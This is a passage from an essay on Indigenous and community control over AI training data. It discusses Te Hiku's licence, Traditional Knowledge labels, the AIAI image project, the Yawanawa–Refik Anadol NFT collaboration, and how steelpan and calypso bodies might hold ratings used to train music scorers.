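Other organisations have adopted the licence. A New Zealand government lab uses it by default for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. But the licence works best against people who have agreed to it. Guidelines from the University of Waikato (2024) note that intellectual property law still doesn't fully protect Māori data, so Te Hiku may have little recourse against a company that records its broadcasts and trains on them.

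### Traditional Knowledge labels

Museums and libraries hold many recordings that communities have never controlled. Local Contexts, an organisation that works with Indigenous communities, offers Traditional Knowledge labels for this situation. A community chooses labels, rewrites them in its own words and asks the institution to display them next to the item. The community can use them to ask for credit, rule out commercial use, or explain that a song belongs to a certain season or that only women should hear it.

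In 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded Passamaquoddy people in Maine on wax cylinders. The Library of Congress holds the cylinders, but it now displays labels from the Passamaquoddy with the recordings online. In these labels, the Passamaquoddy explain how to credit them, encourage educational use and state that the material is not for sale. Listeners see these conditions before they play a song.

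The labels have no legal force of their own, and they work only if someone reads them. A program that collects audio for training can easily collect the audio without its label. The New Zealand lab deals with a similar problem by putting the licence wording inside the image, report or video. The Nation could put its conditions in the ratings file, but a scorer trained on the file wouldn't include them unless the company added them.

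### AIAI and its image tool

Artists could also put their criticism into a tool of their own. *AIAI*, short for "Artificial Intelligence, Art and Indigeneity", is a small research project that began in 2023. It brought together Indigenous artists, writers and teachers from Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil and Chile and non-Indigenous researchers and artist-technologists in the UK and Ireland. Thydêwá, a Brazilian non-profit, also took part.

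The AIAI Project first experimented with Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The prompts in its preliminary findings, *‘These Aren’t My Relatives!’*, range from "Brazil, Indigenous, ritual, dance, smoke" to just the names of peoples, such as Tikuna and Kaingang. As the title suggests, one of the results was poorly received.

In early 2024 the group began designing its own image tool with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight generator. This gave the artists a say in the pictures and also in data security and the model's energy use, which Midjourney's customers don't get to decide. But Stable Diffusion's developers had trained it on pictures from across the web, so the new tool started with many of the same stereotypes.

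So far the project has produced a prototype, exhibitions in Leeds, Santiago and Dublin, and a book, *Artificial Intelligence, Art and Indigeneity*, which University of London Press published in September 2026. The book also has contributors from Peru. Its Indigenous authors wrote their chapters in Spanish or Portuguese, and they discuss both AI's distortions and its use for imagining Indigenous futures. Anyone can read the book for free, including Midjourney's staff. Free access helps other communities learn from the project, but the artists have less control over who profits from their criticism than Te Hiku has over its recordings.

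### The Yawanawa and Refik Anadol

The Yawanawa, a people of around 1,000 who live along the Gregório River in the Brazilian Amazon, chose to work with a well-known outsider. They have a history of resisting outside control. In Forest Trends' *Life Plan Yawanawa* (2019), Tashka Yawanawa recalls that they expelled all non-Indigenous people from their territory in 1982.

The Yawanawa's collaboration with Refik Anadol, a Turkish-American digital artist, grew out of a visit to the village of Aldeia Sagrada in September 2022 (Sharma, 2023, *Refik Anadol collaborates with Yawanawá community to create 'Winds of Yawanawa'*). Impact One, an investment initiative, commissioned the work. Anadol told Art Basel in 2024 that two Yawanawa sisters, Nawashahu and Mukashahu, made about 30 artworks for it. His studio trained an AI model on these and its own work, and produced 1,000 digital pictures that move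 according to wind and temperature readings from the village. He used AI partly because more pictures would raise more money.

The pictures went on sale in July 2023 as NFTs, digital certificates of ownership recorded on a blockchain. The House of Fine Art's *Yawanawa x Refik Anadol*, a sales document, lists them at $2,500 each, and three copies of a larger "data sculpture" at $650,000. Anadol and Impact One gave up their share of the revenue so that the Yawanawa could receive the whole creators' share.

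Artnet's *Artist Refik Anadol and the Yawanawá People of Brazil* (2023), a promotional article, reports that the proceeds go to Instituto Nixiwaka, which represents the communities of Aldeia Sagrada and Nova Esperança. The House of Fine Art says three chiefs, Nixiwaka, Putanny and Isku Kua, are to decide how to spend the money. The plans included buildings, an education programme and a gathering of Amazonian peoples. Anadol said in 2024 that the project had raised $2.5 million, which the community was using to build up the village and create its first museum and first school.

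The 1,000 pictures would fetch exactly $2.5 million at their list price, so the figure may leave out commissions and any sales of the sculpture. Artnet calls the distribution of the money "inherently transparent" because it is on a blockchain. A blockchain can show that a payment reached the institute's account, but donors would need ordinary records and photographs to know whether anyone had built a school.

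In December 2026 the project returned as *The Forest Remembers: Winds of Yawanawa* at Art Basel Miami Beach, with the 1,000 digital works, new canvases by the sisters and prints of their drawings. Valentina Di Liscia of the art magazine Hyperallergic asked the participants how they could reconcile the project with AI's threats to Indigenous lands. Her examples were data centres, mining and water use, which United South and Eastern Tribes, an organisation of tribal nations in the US, has documented. She published the participants' answers in *Why Did an Amazonian Indigenous Group Partner With Refik Anadol* (Di Liscia, 2026).

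Chief Nixiwaka replied that technology would keep growing whether or not Indigenous peoples took part. He argued that "if we are inside, we can carry the voice of the forest" to the people making decisions. He said the Yawanawa couldn't answer for the technology industry, but he asked people who work with AI to look at the places its minerals and water come from. Chief Putanny wanted criticism to suggest a way forward. She thought Anadol had brought the work back to their home, and that at least some of the money from the technology now goes to the forest and the people who look after it.

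Mariana Maia, who helped arrange the collaboration, acknowledged the contradiction. She said that the project's good results didn't cancel out AI's effects on the environment, but that Indigenous peoples shouldn't have to avoid new technology to be consistent.

Maia's answer is the most persuasive. The Yawanawa receive the money, while the data centres Di Liscia asks about mostly affect other peoples, who get nothing from the sale. Nixiwaka is right that staying away wouldn't stop the industry. It is less clear whether selling art gives the Yawanawa much influence over it, though Anadol says the project led to an invitation for the chiefs to speak at Davos.

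Training a scorer like the carver's would use little electricity. Fine-tuning for three and a half hours on a 700-watt processor takes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric oven uses in an hour or two. The company that trained the underlying model would have used far more.

The collaboration also leaves open who controls the feedback and the model. Anadol says the sisters loved this use of AI, but neither he nor the gallery explains whether the sisters could reject any of the 1,000 pictures. The published terms cover the money in detail, but not who keeps the trained model or whether the studio could use it for something else.

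It is also unclear who speaks for all the Yawanawa. Instituto Nixiwaka represents two communities. *The Forest Is Our Future*, from the conservation group WILD, describes a Yawanawá Leadership Council under Chief Tashka, which works with WILD on the people's long-term plan. The council may be happy with Anadol's project, but a developer who wanted to give the model to "the Yawanawa" would have to ask both bodies who should receive it.

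### What community control costs

Te Hiku had more money and time than most small traditions could expect. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) traces the funding for Te Hiku's speech research to a Māori claim over the radio spectrum used for 4G phones. According to RNZ, Te Hiku's language-technology project, Papa Reo, has seven years of state funding from 2020, which runs out around 2027.

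Another Māori project depends on gifts. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, has helped build a synthetic Māori voice. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Google offered the team an unrestricted award that nobody had applied for. Keegan thinks three iwi, rather than the university, should be the voice's guardians, and is discussing this with them. A local company has donated a year of hosting and computing power, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). Someone will have to pay for the second year, and if the iwi can't, their legal control won't keep the voice running.

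A small scorer can be inexpensive to run. If a suitable processor rents for $2 an hour, running it all year costs about $17,500, and running it ten hours a week costs about $1,000 a year. Paying someone to maintain the scorer will usually cost more. Even large Indigenous nations bring in outside help. UBC Indigenous Initiatives reports that the Cherokee Nation, which has more than 450,000 citizens, has worked with several companies and with interns from MIT. The Nation's AI task force also recommended a questionnaire for any company that wants to work with the Nation. A much smaller community could copy this questionnaire for almost nothing.

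A community's own model may also perform worse than a commercial one. For a University of Waikato report on Māori language models, researchers gathered a Māori Bible, old news articles and parliamentary debates, and added text that Google Translate had translated into Māori. A model trained on this data could easily learn Google Translate's mistakes.

Te Hiku is an encouraging exception. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) cites a Time magazine report that Te Hiku's speech recogniser was 92% accurate and did better than similar attempts by large technology companies. But Te Hiku had decades of archived radio, and speech recognition has a fairly clear right answer. A steelpan generator trained on a few hundred performances would have neither advantage. Pannists would probably do better to control a scorer and let a company supply the generator.

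The company could then send each finished piece to a server that the bands control and get a score back. This would be practical for filtering, but slow and expensive for tuning, which can require very many scores. If the bands ended the agreement, they could switch off the company's access immediately. The generator would keep whatever it had already learned, but its output would no longer be filtered.

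When a community takes control from a company, disputes over the data and models can also arise among its own members. If one of Te Hiku's five iwi wanted to leave, for example, it could ask for its speakers' recordings back, but it couldn't remove their influence from a shared model without retraining. Putting elders in charge may frustrate younger people with different plans. Hill reports that Māori technologist Amber Craig warns that giving data to outside companies sends its value away from the community. Keeping the data in the community preserves that value, but the people who hold the data still have to decide how to share the value.

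### Could a calypso association or steelband body do it?

Indigenous data sovereignty belongs to Indigenous peoples, and Leonard and colleagues stress that only they can exercise it. Trinidad's pannists can't claim that right merely because a small community invented the steelpan, but they can use the same methods. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance notes interest in applying CARE beyond Indigenous data, and a steel band is free to sign a contract with similar terms.

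Pan Trinbago is the obvious candidate to hold steelpan ratings because steelbands are its members and it already trains judges and handles score sheets. But it also runs the Panorama competition, so it might be tempted to use a scorer trained on the ratings to promote its own criteria. If it earned a fee each time a company used the scorer, it would also profit from generated music that replaces commissioned work by its members' arrangers.

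A separate trust would reduce these conflicts. The bands could elect the trustees, who would have to publish what companies paid and where the money went. The University of the West Indies has recorded and transcribed band rehearsals, so it might have some of the skills to run the server. As with Keegan's Māori voice, the university could maintain the technology without becoming its guardian. The trust should keep its own copy of the file in case the university loses interest or funding.

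For calypso, the Trinbago Unified Calypsonians' Organisation would be a riskier choice because it depends partly on the government's goodwill, and a ratings file could show which calypsonians gave high marks to a song attacking the prime minister. The organisation should therefore store raters' names separately from their scores, or let a body outside Trinidad hold the names.

Calypsonians in Montserrat and St Vincent may not want a Trinidadian organisation to hold their ratings. They could form a regional trust, or each association could keep its own file and agree to combine them for a particular scorer. A singer who trusts none of the associations could keep her ratings and license them herself. Nobody owns calypso as a whole, so it doesn't need a single guardian, and several competing scorers might represent calypsonians' disagreements better than one. The same freedom would be dangerous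 for a clan's crest, because a company turned down by the proper custodians could look for someone else willing to sell.
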